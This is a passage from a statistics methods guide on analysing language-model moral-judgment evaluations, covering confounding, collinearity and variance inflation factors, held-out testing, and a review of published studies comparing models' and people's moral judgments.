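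Noncollapsibility cannot explain why the coefficient fell from 0.80 to 0.10 in the invented evaluation. Adding an uncorrelated predictor can only move a coefficient away from zero, as Mood points out in *Logistic Regression*, so the fall must come from the relation between deception and harm. But noncollapsibility can hide confounding, because a coefficient may stay the same when one process lowers it and the other raises it. In simulations reported in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021), the change in a coefficient could understate or overstate the confounding. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), confounding produces large biases much more easily than noncollapsibility does.

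Item intercepts also reduce the problem for features of the items. If the evaluator leaves out harm, the item intercepts absorb the part of harm that deception does not predict. Their standard deviation rises from 1.25 to about 1.44, and the coefficient on deception stays on the same scale. The ordinary logistic regression suggested earlier for a single model with one row per item has no item intercepts, so leaving out harm can change the scale of its coefficient on deception.

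The safer comparison is the *average difference in choice probability*. To calculate it, the evaluator uses the fitted regression to predict each item's probability of rejection, raises each deception score by one standard deviation while leaving harm alone, predicts again, and averages the changes. In one of Mood's examples, adding an uncorrelated predictor raised a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005 but changed an average effect of this kind only from 0.143 to 0.142.

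If the models in the invented evaluation reject about half of the options overall, the average difference in rejection rate for deception is 13 percentage points when the regression omits harm and 2 points (95% interval about −5 to 8) when it includes harm. Percentage points are easier to understand than logits.

Evaluators who prefer to stay on the logit scale can use the method in Karlson, Holm and Breen's *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* (2012). They first predict harm from deception and keep the *residual*, the part of harm that deception does not predict. They then fit one regression with deception and this residual, and another with deception and harm. Both regressions predict the choices equally well, so their coefficients are on the same scale, and the difference between the two deception coefficients reflects confounding.

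### Testing whether deception improves predictions

A *likelihood-ratio test* compares how well two regressions fit when one contains all the features of the other and at least one more:

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with deception and harm − log-likelihood with harm only)

If deception has no effect, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the invented evaluation, adding deception to a regression that already includes harm gives a statistic of about 0.24 (p = 0.62), while adding harm to one that already includes deception gives about 24 (p < 0.001). Both regressions need the item intercepts; otherwise the test treats the 7,200 responses as independent.

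For a single feature, the test usually agrees with the confidence interval, so it is more useful for testing several features at once. When neither deception nor harm is individually significant, the evaluator can remove both and see whether the fit becomes significantly worse. If it does, at least one of them helps to predict the choices, though the evaluator can't tell which from these items.

A regression can also fit its data well by matching chance patterns in the particular items. To check for this, the evaluator can divide the 120 items into ten groups of 12, fit the regression to nine groups, and predict the choices in the tenth. After repeating this for every group, the evaluator compares how accurate the predictions are when they use harm alone and when they use both harm and deception.

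The evaluator must hold out whole items. In the earlier example, the item intercept raised the boiler dilemma's rejection rate from 62% to 85%. If the evaluator holds out only six of that dilemma's 60 answers, the regression can estimate the intercept from the other 54 and predict about 85% for the missing six, almost as well with useless features as with good ones. If the whole dilemma is held out, the regression has to predict the answers from the dilemma's ratings. For the same reason, the evaluator must keep all variations of a scenario in the same group.

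A feature can predict choices on held-out items without being the right one, so the evaluator also needs to test how much it adds to its rivals. Deception alone accounts for about 24% of the variance between items on the logit scale, because it is a good proxy for harm. Harm alone accounts for 42%, and adding deception leaves this figure at 42%.

Held-out items from the same set have the same correlation between deception and harm, so items from another source, where the correlation may differ, are a harder test. If it were only 0.2 in the new items, a regression on deception alone would give a coefficient of about 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.30, and an evaluator who expected 0.80 would see that something was wrong.

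### Too many features and too many analyses

The invented evaluation has 120 items, which is 24 per feature with five features but would be only six per feature with 20. In a linear regression on 120 items, 20 features unrelated to the choices would still explain about 17% of the variance between items on average. If the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 features was significant at the 5% level.

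An evaluator with four rival features can include or leave out each one, which gives 16 possible regressions that contain deception, or 32 if there are two ways to count refusals. Someone who tries them all and reports only the one in which deception does best has not run a fair test, even if every regression is defensible.

Before collecting the models' answers, the evaluator should therefore write down not just the list of features but also the equation, the treatment of refusals, the smallest effect of interest and the comparison that will decide the question. The evaluator can still explore other ideas, as long as the report labels them as exploratory. In their study of Reddit dilemmas, Chen and colleagues preregistered the experiment (recorded the plan publicly in advance) and presented their analysis of the dilemmas' consequences as exploratory.

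If the models' answers are already available, the evaluator can split the items in half, as suggested for features that a language model proposes, but the estimates will be less precise. With 60 items, the 95% interval for deception would extend about 0.57 on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.40 for the full set.

### When not to control for a rival

Deceiving the tenants about their boiler is serious largely because it can harm them. If they knew the boiler had failed its safety check, they could stop using it. A regression that holds harm constant leaves out this reason for rejecting the lie. It measures whether the models reject the more deceptive of two equally harmful options.

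Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, distinguish between a *total effect*, which includes every route, and a *direct effect*, which remains when the analyst blocks some of the routes. Controlling for harm blocks the route from deception through harm to rejection. This is right if the evaluator claims that the models object to deception in itself, but it is *over-control* if the claim is that they avoid deceiving people for whatever reason. A model that rejects lies only because they hurt people may have no direct response to deception and still be reliably honest when it matters.

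The deception-only coefficient of 0.80 is not the total effect of deception either, because some of the harm does not come from the deception. Suppose the landlord's option also cancels the boiler repair. That would endanger the tenants even if the letter told them the truth, so that harm is a rival explanation for the model's choice. Coders could separately rate harm that happens because someone believes the lie and harm that would happen anyway. The evaluator would then control only for the second kind to estimate the total effect, and for both kinds to estimate the direct effect.

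### Reading the coefficients of the rivals

A regression designed to test the effect of deception also produces coefficients for harm, illegality, promise-breaking and the number affected. Reading each of these as the effect of its feature is a mistake that Westreich and Greenland call the *Table 2 fallacy*, because medical papers often present such coefficients together in their second table.

Their example is a regression of stroke risk on HIV infection, smoking and age. In the simplest version, smoking and age affect the risks of both infection and stroke, so the analyst must control for them to estimate the effect of HIV. The coefficient on HIV is then a total effect, but the coefficient on smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient on age leaves out the effects of age that run through smoking or HIV.

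The number of people affected raises the same problem in the invented evaluation. A fraud against a thousand people usually does more harm than a fraud against one, so the number may influence the models mainly through harm. The coefficient on the number affected could then be close to zero if the regression also includes harm, and an evaluator would be wrong to conclude from it that the models ignore how many people get hurt.

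A rival feature, such as harm, may have rivals of its own. Suppose nobody rated whether the victims were vulnerable, and vulnerability makes an option both more harmful and more likely to be rejected. The coefficient on harm would then be too high. The coefficient on deception could still be accurate if vulnerability is related to deception only through harm. The coefficient of 1.00 on harm is therefore weaker evidence about harm than the fall from 0.80 to 0.10 is about deception. To claim that harm drives the choices, the evaluator would need to list harm's rivals and test harm against them in a separate regression.

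Researchers disagree about whether to report these coefficients. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises against interpreting them. Westreich and Greenland allow it if the writer states what kind of effect each one estimates, but they suggest a simpler table that shows only the main effect under different sets of controls. For the invented evaluation, this table would give the coefficient on deception when controlling for no rivals, for harm only, and for all four rivals. A note would list the features in each regression.

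## What studies of language models have found

Researchers have applied parts of this procedure to language models since at least 2023, but rarely all of it. Some coded existing stories, and others built the features into new dilemmas. Two recent studies used the models' own judgments as predictors. The results below describe particular models at particular dates, and developers have since replaced many of those models.

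### One factor at a time

MoCa (Nie et al., 2023) is an early example. Its 206 stories come from 24 cognitive science papers published between 1976 and 2021. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62, it is whether an action is morally permissible.

Four of the five factors in the moral stories are the ones on Christensen's list, such as personal force and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The fifth is whether the agent intervenes on the threat, such as a hijacked plane, or on the people it might hit. The original papers had already specified these factors, so nobody had to code the moral stories again. Two annotators coded the causal stories, and both assigned 89% of the codes that either one assigned.

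People gave 25 yes/no answers to each story, and a range of models answered the same stories in April and October 2023. GPT-4 came closest to people on the moral stories, but its verdict ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") matched theirs on only 42% of them.

To find out how each factor affected the answers, the researchers calculated its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE):

AMCE = average rate of "yes" in stories with the attribute − average rate of "yes" in stories with the opposite attribute

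In the causal stories, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to say that an event caused the outcome if the event was abnormal. This effect is "marginal" because it averages over everything else that varies between the stories.

The AMCE comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which researchers randomly assign the attributes of the options that people judge. Randomisation balances the other attributes on average, so the difference between the two rates estimates the effect of the attribute in question. Without randomisation, other attributes can confound an AMCE, as they can any other comparison of averages. For instance, the hypothetical model that responds only to harm would have an AMCE of 25 points for deception.

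Nobody randomised the factors in MoCa. Nie and colleagues argue that the factors should be close to random across stories from many papers with different aims, but they acknowledge that their selection of stories could have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which come from only four papers. One source is the revised set by Christensen and colleagues, in which using the victim as a means is still 17 percentage points more common in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones. In that set, a model that ignored personal force, but whose approval fell by 40 points when the victim was used as a means, would still have an AMCE for personal force of about −7 points.

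With that caution, the models seemed to differ from people and from each other. People were more accepting of harm when the agent's own life was also at stake, while GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, tended to be less accepting of it. Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT were, like people, less accepting of harm that involved personal force. No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, a result Nie and colleagues treat as inconclusive.

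They also tested whether a model could have done the coding. They gave text-davinci-002 the relevant passage from each story and asked which attribute it contained. The model identified 71% of the moral attributes correctly, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common attribute. It scored 58% on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, below the 62.5% from always giving the more common answer. Coding that inaccurate would make the means/side-effect feature look unimportant in a regression, even if it strongly influenced the choices.

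### Features built into the dilemmas

An evaluator who writes new dilemmas can prevent some of the correlations that MoCa inherited. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in a template that fixed the causal structure of each dilemma. They then assembled eight versions of each of 50 scenarios, for a total of 400 items. The versions covered every combination of three features: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or inevitable, and whether it resulted from an act or an omission. Because each combination appears equally often, the three features are uncorrelated.

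In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. In the versions where this loss is inevitable, the city would have closed the park for construction anyway. In the versions with an omission, Noor's colleague renovates the park and Noor does not prevent it.

The researchers also considered two rival features, the amount of harm and the amount of good. Before the main study, 80 people rated both in ten of the scenarios, and their ratings did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions. Earlier work had suggested that severe harm could drown out the other features, so the main study used only mild outcomes. In it, 100 people rated how permissible the agent's action was and whether the agent intended the harm. A Bayesian mixed-effects regression with random effects for items and participants gave these differences,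 with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The first two features had small effects in the predicted direction. The researchers had also expected people to judge acts less permissible than omissions. They report no credible effect, but the interval for permissibility excludes zero in the opposite direction, so people seem to have judged acts slightly more permissible.

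This may be because the omission versions always add a second person, who does the harm. The comparison is therefore partly between harming the residents oneself and letting a colleague do it. Fränken and colleagues suggest that having several agents may have changed people's intuitions. Crossing three features removes the correlations among them, but it can't separate one of them from something else that always changes with it, such as the presence of a second person here.

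The average ratings from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude 2.1 showed much the same pattern. Both rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end or avoidable, and neither rated acts clearly differently from omissions. The comparison covered only ten scenarios and two models that are now several generations old, so it is mainly of interest for its method.

#### Adding context to a scenario

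Sauter and Schirmer instead used the variations described earlier to compare each scenario with an edited copy of itself. In one base scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The *consequentialist* version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The *emotional* version adds the hostages' terrified screams, and the *relational* version replaces the hostages with "your family".

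For each edit, the researchers subtracted the probability of breaking the moral rule in the base scenario from the probability in the edited one. The average of these differences is again an AMCE, but it is better protected against confounding than MoCa's because anything about the hostage dilemma that stays the same in both versions cancels out.

The study tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning features switched off. The edits to the scenarios made nearly all models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed the rules in the base scenarios shifted about as much as the others. Most models responded most strongly to the consequentialist edits, although some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.

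The three kinds of edit were not equally common for every moral rule, but that probably doesn't explain this order, since the consequentialist edits also had the largest average effect within seven of the ten rules.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios gave the reverse order. Relational edits raised the rate of rule-breaking by 12.2 points, emotional edits by 10.5 and consequentialist edits by 8.3. Sauter and Schirmer also fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression with intercepts for participants and scenarios, and they report that people were significantly sensitive to all three edits.

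The order is much less certain than the shifts. Each participant saw only one of a scenario's four versions, so each version received about 33 answers. Sampling error alone gives the 3.9-point gap between relational and consequentialist edits a 95% margin of up to about 5 points either way. The human figures also come from 20 scenarios under four rules, while the models' order comes from the full set. It is reasonable to conclude that people do not share the models' marked preference for consequentialist edits, but the data do not establish that relational edits move people most.

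The edits may also differ in strength. In the hostage dilemma, the consequentialist version adds a new benefit, preventing further crimes, so it changes the stakes as well as drawing attention to them. The consequentialist and emotional scenarios average 10 and 12.5 words longer than the base scenarios, and the relational ones only 1.5. Sauter and Schirmer note that they did not include morally irrelevant edits as a control. If coders rated how much extra benefit, distress or closeness each edit conveyed, a regression could compare edits of similar strength.

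The researchers also asked whether a model that agrees with people on the base scenarios shifts as people do when the scenarios are edited. Among the best-aligned models from the six providers, GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, at 65%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed only 35% of the time, yet its shifts had the highest correlations with people's for the consequentialist and emotional edits (0.52 and 0.61). But with 20 scenarios, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 3 of the 18 correlations listed for these models are that large. The results are therefore stronger evidence that base agreement is a poor guide to a model's shifts than evidence of which model shifts most like people.

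In one part of the work, Sauter and Schirmer tested Llama 3.1 8B on held-out scenarios. They used 106 training scenarios per edit to find a direction in the model's internal activations associated with the added context. Adding or subtracting this direction raised or lowered the model's sensitivity on the 32 held-out scenarios. This model's sensitivity, at least, is not limited to the scenarios on which they measured it.

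#### Dilemmas shown as pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues built many more features into their items in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026). The *conceptual* variables, which describe the action, are personal force, harm as a means, and benefit to the agent. Their eight combinations apply to each of 23 dilemmas. The *character* variables, which describe the people involved, include species, race, profession and age. A program combined the variables into 84,240 samples, each with a text description and a picture.

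The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B, LLaVA 1.6 34B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. Each model received the dilemmas as plain text, as a picture that contained the text, and as a caption that the model had written for the picture.

The clearest result comes from varying the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1 in nine dilemmas, with the characters' attributes held fixed. With text, Llama 3.2 90B's rate of choosing to act rose from about 10% at the worst ratio to 60% at the best. With pictures, it stayed between 30% and 35%. LLaVA chose to act about 10% of the time with text and almost always with pictures. In most models, captions gave results close to those for plain text, so the extra detail in the scene does not explain the difference between text and pictures.

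Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from deliberate to intuitive reasoning, by analogy with dual-process theories of human judgment. But the flat curves show only that the ratio stopped predicting the choices, not that the model used anything like intuition. A model that always acts when it receives a picture would produce a flat curve, whatever the reason it acts.

For the conceptual and character variables together, the team used *stepwise* logistic regression, which adds or removes features one at a time depending on how much each improves the fit. This is risky for testing rival explanations. If deception and harm are highly correlated, whichever fits slightly better can enter first and keep the other out. The usual p-values also don't account for the search, so they make the selected features look more certain than they are. The first problem is less serious in a crossed design,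 because uncorrelated features don't explain the same variation, but the second remains. An evaluator who already knows which features to test can include them all in the equation from the start.

The number of samples is also a poor guide to how far the results generalise, because the 71,895 samples that vary one character feature at a time come from only 23 dilemmas, and the 10,240 that vary several features together all come from the trolley problem. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes answers nearly deterministic. Some combinations of features may therefore have unanimous answers, in which case Firth's penalty is useful.

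### Judgments as predictors

A verdict can be a sensible predictor when the question is how one judgment relates to another, though it cannot be used to explain itself. Two studies from 2026 examine such relationships.

#### Do judgments of single acts add up?

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's judgment of a person who has done two things is the sum of its judgments of each act separately. The study used 229 short descriptions of acts, each assigned to one of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (another name for purity). A language model labelled the intensity of each act, from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue.

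Three people then labelled all the acts without seeing the existing labels or the answers of the models under evaluation. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement) of 0.90 for foundations and 0.95 for intensity. The original intensity labels matched the people's median on 90% of acts and were within one level of it on all but one.

Ten models took part, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, when all it knew about each was a single act. The researchers turned these choices into *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess. Every act starts at 1,000 points, gains points when the model prefers it, and gains more for beating a highly rated act than a poorly rated one. The models then made the same kind of choice between 160 profiles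 of people who had each done two acts. The analysis is a linear regression for each model:

profile rating = constant + slope × (rating of first act + rating of second act)

The sum of the values the models gave to single acts explained, on average, 73% of the variance in their ratings of profiles that combined those acts. The slope would be 1 if the models simply added up the acts, but it averaged 0.86. Errors in the ratings can also flatten a slope, so Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated judge that adds perfectly. Its slope was 0.97, and correcting for this raised the models' average to 0.89. The correction does not account for real models sometimes choosing inconsistently, because the simulated judge always chose the option with the higher value.

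Ratings also departed from addition when profiles included extreme acts. The researchers compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues. The act ratings summed to nearly the same total in both groups on average, but the first group's profiles rated 35 points higher. By the usual Elo formula, this corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons, or 0.20 logits. The gap was positive in all ten models and remained so when the researchers regrouped the profiles by the human intensity labels. On five pairs of this type, 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same profile in each pair.

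These 160 profiles are built from only 20 acts, with one fixed act for each combination of foundation and non-zero intensity. The comparison above therefore depends on five extreme virtues, five minor wrongs and five minor virtues. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling each model's choices, so the intervals measure how much the gap might change if the models judged the same profiles again, but not how much it might change with five different extreme virtues.

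When one model rated a profile higher than the sum predicted, other models tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.57. The models may share a way of combining acts, or they may all respond to something about these particular acts when they appear together. Building new profiles from several different acts at each level would help distinguish these explanations.

#### Do motives explain judgments of character?

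*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) examined judgments of a whistleblower. In its scenario, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the physician's character and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest, and a hostile wish to harm a colleague. The human ratings came from two published samples, of 125 and 742 people. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, some of which were first released in 2024.

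The models broadly agreed with people about who was the better person. But they gave a different account of the physician's motives. The table below shows how much ratings changed on a six-point scale when the physician reported the fraud rather than staying silent, using the smaller human sample:

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
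| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People did not think that a physician who reported fraud was more concerned with helping others, and they suspected the physician of more hostility. Every model, however, attributed a desire to help to the physician.

Wu and Dreher then regressed the character rating on all four motives, controlling for what the physician did and which version of the story the respondent had read. They also tested whether each motive's coefficient differed between people and models. For people, each additional point of hostility was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. For most models, the coefficient was closer to zero, between −0.07 and 0.01. The difference between people and models was significant for every model except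 Gemini, which missed the cut-off too narrowly to be a meaningful exception (p = 0.051).

The result is firmer for some models than for others. Each model gave 200 responses per condition in each of the two versions, with a different demographic profile in each prompt. When the researchers drew smaller samples, the same size as the human samples, the hostility difference stayed significant in more than 99% of draws for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but in only 75% for Llama and 59% for GPT-4o. The profiles made little difference to the ratings, so the responses are closer to repeated answers from one model than to answers from 200 different people.

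Another difficulty is that many ratings were bunched at the top of the scale. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of responses gave the maximum score to all three questions about duty. Gemini's duty ratings did not vary at all when the physician reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator. Bunching alone can shrink the coefficient that relates a motive to character. The ordinal regression described earlier handles such ratings better. The researchers checked that the questions within each scale gave consistent answers (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.82), but consistent answers can still be bunched at the maximum.

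Wu and Dreher also gave the models the two versions of the story that the human samples had received. In one, the events had just happened in the respondent's own team, and in the other, the respondent had heard about them later. The human sample that received the second version rated duty 0.34 points lower. All five models passed an equivalence test with bounds of 0.20 points, so any average difference between the versions was small. The two human samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with the version they received.

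### Which steps the studies took

None of the six studies uses every step of the procedure. In the table, a dash means that the results above did not rely on that step.

| Study | Features set without seeing the answers | Reliability | Several features in one regression | Item effects | Correlated features | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | Causal stories only | — | — | — | — |
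| Fränken and colleagues | Yes, built in | Average harm and good compared | Yes | Yes, for people | Crossed design | — |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Yes, built in | — | — | Each scenario compared with itself | One edit at a time | For steering only |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, built in | — | Yes, stepwise | Dilemmas repeated across conditions | Crossed design | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | High agreement | — | — | Crossed design | — |
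| Wu and Dreher | No | Consistency within scales | Yes | Only one scenario | — | — |

The lack of a joint regression matters most for MoCa. Whether GPT-4 really shared people's reluctance about personal force in 2023 depends on what else distinguished the stories that involved it. Nie and colleagues released their stories and codes, so an evaluator could fit all five moral factors together, with an intercept for each story, though the estimates would be imprecise with only 62 moral stories.

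A joint regression would also change how to read another result from Zhang and colleagues. In their ratings of single acts, acts involving sanctity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and acts involving authority had the highest in eight. These averages depend on how good or bad the acts in each group are, so a low average for sanctity doesn't show that the models care least about it. A set with more serious sanctity violations would have a lower average, and a model that cared a great deal about sanctity would rate those violations lower still.

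The researchers also calculated averages for just the 20 acts used in the profiles, which balances the intensity labels but leaves only four acts per foundation. A better test would regress the ratings of all 229 acts on foundation, intensity and their interaction. If a model gives a foundation more weight, its ratings should rise more steeply from extreme wrongs to extreme virtues for acts in that foundation.

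In the whistleblower study, each respondent rated motives and character together, which leaves room for a halo effect. Asking a model about motives in one conversation and character in another would reduce this. The hostility result also comes from a single story about medical billing, so it is unclear whether these models give less weight to hostile motives in general or only to this physician's. Repeating the study with other whistleblowers and other kinds of wrongdoing would help settle this.

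## When moral features are correlated across items

In the invented evaluation, the coefficient on deception fell to 0.10 when harm was added to the regression, but its 95% interval ran from −0.30 to 0.50. The interval is wide partly because deception and harm have a correlation of 0.7. Only about 30 of the 120 dilemmas are high on one feature and low on the other, and the regression relies mainly on those to separate the two. Statisticians call correlation among the features in a regression *collinearity*.

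Almost any realistic set of dilemmas has some correlated moral features. Legislatures ban many acts because the acts do serious harm, so grave harms tend to be illegal. Grave harms are also often intentional, and their descriptions are upsetting to read. In the everyday stories that Knutson's team used, harm and illegality belonged to the same factor.

The halo effect described earlier can add to the correlation. According to *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, judging an act immoral makes it seem more harmful. A child whose parents say something is just wrong may come to see harm in it, and the perceived harm then strengthens the judgment. Gray and Keeney reportedly found a correlation of 0.87 between harm and purity, which this process may partly explain.

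### The variance inflation factor

The effect of collinearity on a coefficient is easiest to work out for a linear regression. Suppose the evaluator first predicts the deception ratings from all the other features. R² is the share of the variance in deception that this regression explains, and the residual is the part of deception that it leaves unexplained. In the full regression, the coefficient on deception depends only on this residual, because the rest of deception moves together with the other features. A coefficient is more precise when its feature varies more, so the variation that counts is the variation in the residual:

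variance of the coefficient = error variance / ((1 − R²) × sum of squares of deception)

The sum of squares adds up each item's squared distance from the average deception rating. If deception were uncorrelated with the other features, R² would be zero and the variance would be the error variance divided by the sum of squares. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the *variance inflation factor* (VIF):

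VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of the square root of the VIF. With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49 and a VIF of 1 / 0.51, or 1.96.

The table applies this to the invented evaluation, assuming only the correlation changes. The last column is the chance of a significant result if the true coefficient on deception is 0.50.

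| Correlation | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | 120 items are worth | 95% interval for deception | Chance of detecting 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 120 | ±0.29 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.4 | 61 | ±0.40 | 69% |
| 0.87 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 29 | ±0.58 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 23 | ±0.66 | 32% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the 120 dilemmas provide about as much information on the separate coefficients as 23 dilemmas with uncorrelated features would. These figures are approximate for a mixed-effects logistic regression, but asking the models each question more often would still add very little information.

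### What collinearity does and does not do

When two features are highly correlated, the regression can estimate their combined effect well but not their separate effects. In the invented evaluation, the coefficients on deception and harm add up to 1.10, which is the effect of raising both by one standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval would be ±0.29 for this sum but ±1.28 for the difference between the coefficients. The evaluator would know that the models reject options that are both deceptive and harmful, but would have very little idea which feature matters more.

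The estimates also vary a lot from one set of dilemmas to another. When the coefficient on harm comes out too high, the one on deception usually comes out too low. A few unusual dilemmas can shift much of the estimated effect from one feature to the other, or turn a coefficient negative.

Collinearity makes the coefficients of a linear regression vary more from one set of items to the next, but it does not by itself bias them. If the equation includes the right features in the right form and the ratings are accurate, the estimates are correct on average at any correlation short of 1.

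Collinearity also doesn't worsen predictions for similar items, because errors in the two coefficients mostly cancel out when deception and harm rise together. Predictions are much less precise for items that break this pattern. At a correlation of 0.9, the features' contribution to the logit has a margin of ±0.29 for an option that is one standard deviation above average on both. The margin is ±1.28 for an option that is one standard deviation above average on deception and one below on harm, like the lie about the surprise party.

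### Why cut-offs for the VIF mislead

Many researchers treat a VIF above 10, or sometimes above 4, as a sign that something is wrong with a regression. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, argues against both rules because a coefficient's precision also depends on the number of cases, the spread of the feature and the amount of unexplained variation in the outcome. He compares three hypothetical regressions with the same coefficient and the same spread of the feature. A t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level.

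| VIF | Variance in the outcome explained | Cases | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40% | 100 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 90% | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | 95% | 1,585 | 7.35 |

In the second regression, the higher VIF multiplies the variance of the coefficient by 16 compared with the first. But having less unexplained variation divides the variance by 6, and having four times as many cases divides it by 4, so it ends up a third smaller. Rejecting the second regression because of its VIF would therefore mean losing the more precise estimate.

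An evaluation of a language model is unlikely to have these advantages. The invented evaluation has only 120 items, and deception and harm together explain only 42% of the variance between them. A VIF of 4.1 would be acceptable under the rule of 10, but the evaluator would still miss a deception coefficient of 0.50 about 61% of the time. It is more useful to check whether the interval is narrow enough to answer the question.

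Collinearity also matters less when a result is clear in spite of it. O'Brien quotes the statistician David Belsley and colleagues as writing that "collinearity does not hurt so long as it does not bite." The coefficient on harm is 1.00, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.40. That interval already includes the extra uncertainty from harm's correlation with deception, so discounting the result again for the correlation would be wrong. The correlation is a problem for the result on deception, where the interval is too wide to show whether the effect is negligible.

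A significant estimate from an imprecise regression is probably too large. At a correlation of 0.9, the estimate for deception would have to exceed about 0.66 to be significant, so if the true coefficient were 0.50, every significant positive estimate would overstate it.

A low VIF is not reassuring either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a VIF below some threshold does not justify dismissing the possibility that correlated features have produced a false positive. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's warning to misspecified regressions, such as those that leave out a relevant feature. In the invented evaluation, when deception is the only feature in the equation, its VIF is exactly 1, the lowest possible value, but its coefficient is 0.80 instead of 0.10.

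#### Features that several others predict together

Evaluators sometimes check only the correlations between pairs of features, which can miss a feature that several others predict well together but none predicts well alone. Suppose that in another set of dilemmas, harm, illegality, promise-breaking and the number affected are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.45 with deception. Each then explains about 20% of the variance in deception. Together they explain 81%, which gives deception a VIF of 5.3, the same as if it had a correlation of 0.9 with a single other feature.

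Filtering features by their pairwise correlations would not catch this. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used such a filter in a study of why people disagree about whether a text is offensive or hateful. They started with 327 linguistic features, such as the number of nouns, and kept those whose correlation with every other feature was below 0.5. They grouped the rest into clusters of similar features and picked one from each. This is a practical way to shorten a long list, but it would keep all five features in the example above. The evaluator should also calculate each feature's VIF, which takes one extra regression per feature.

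### What the statistical remedies change

Researchers can remove collinearity in several ways without collecting new data. Each gives tidier numbers by answering a different question or adding an assumption. The table shows the results each method would give on average for the invented evaluation, using the earlier linear approximation. With both features in the equation, the coefficients are 0.10 for deception and 1.00 for harm.

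| Remedy | Deception | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop harm | 0.80 | |
| Combine the two features | 1.01 for the combined score | |
| Replace harm with the part that deception does not predict | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Replace deception with the part that harm does not predict | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| Ridge regression with a moderate penalty | 0.18 | 0.86 |

**Dropping a feature** such as harm makes deception's coefficient include harm's effect, as the earlier comparison of regressions showed. It makes sense only when two ratings measure the same thing. O'Brien's example is predicting students' grades from their scores on two similar achievement tests. With both tests in the equation, each coefficient describes the effect of achievement with achievement held constant, which is not meaningful. An evaluator might likewise drop one of two ratings of how much pain a victim suffers. Deception and harm are different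 features, however closely they are correlated, so this reason for dropping one doesn't apply to them.

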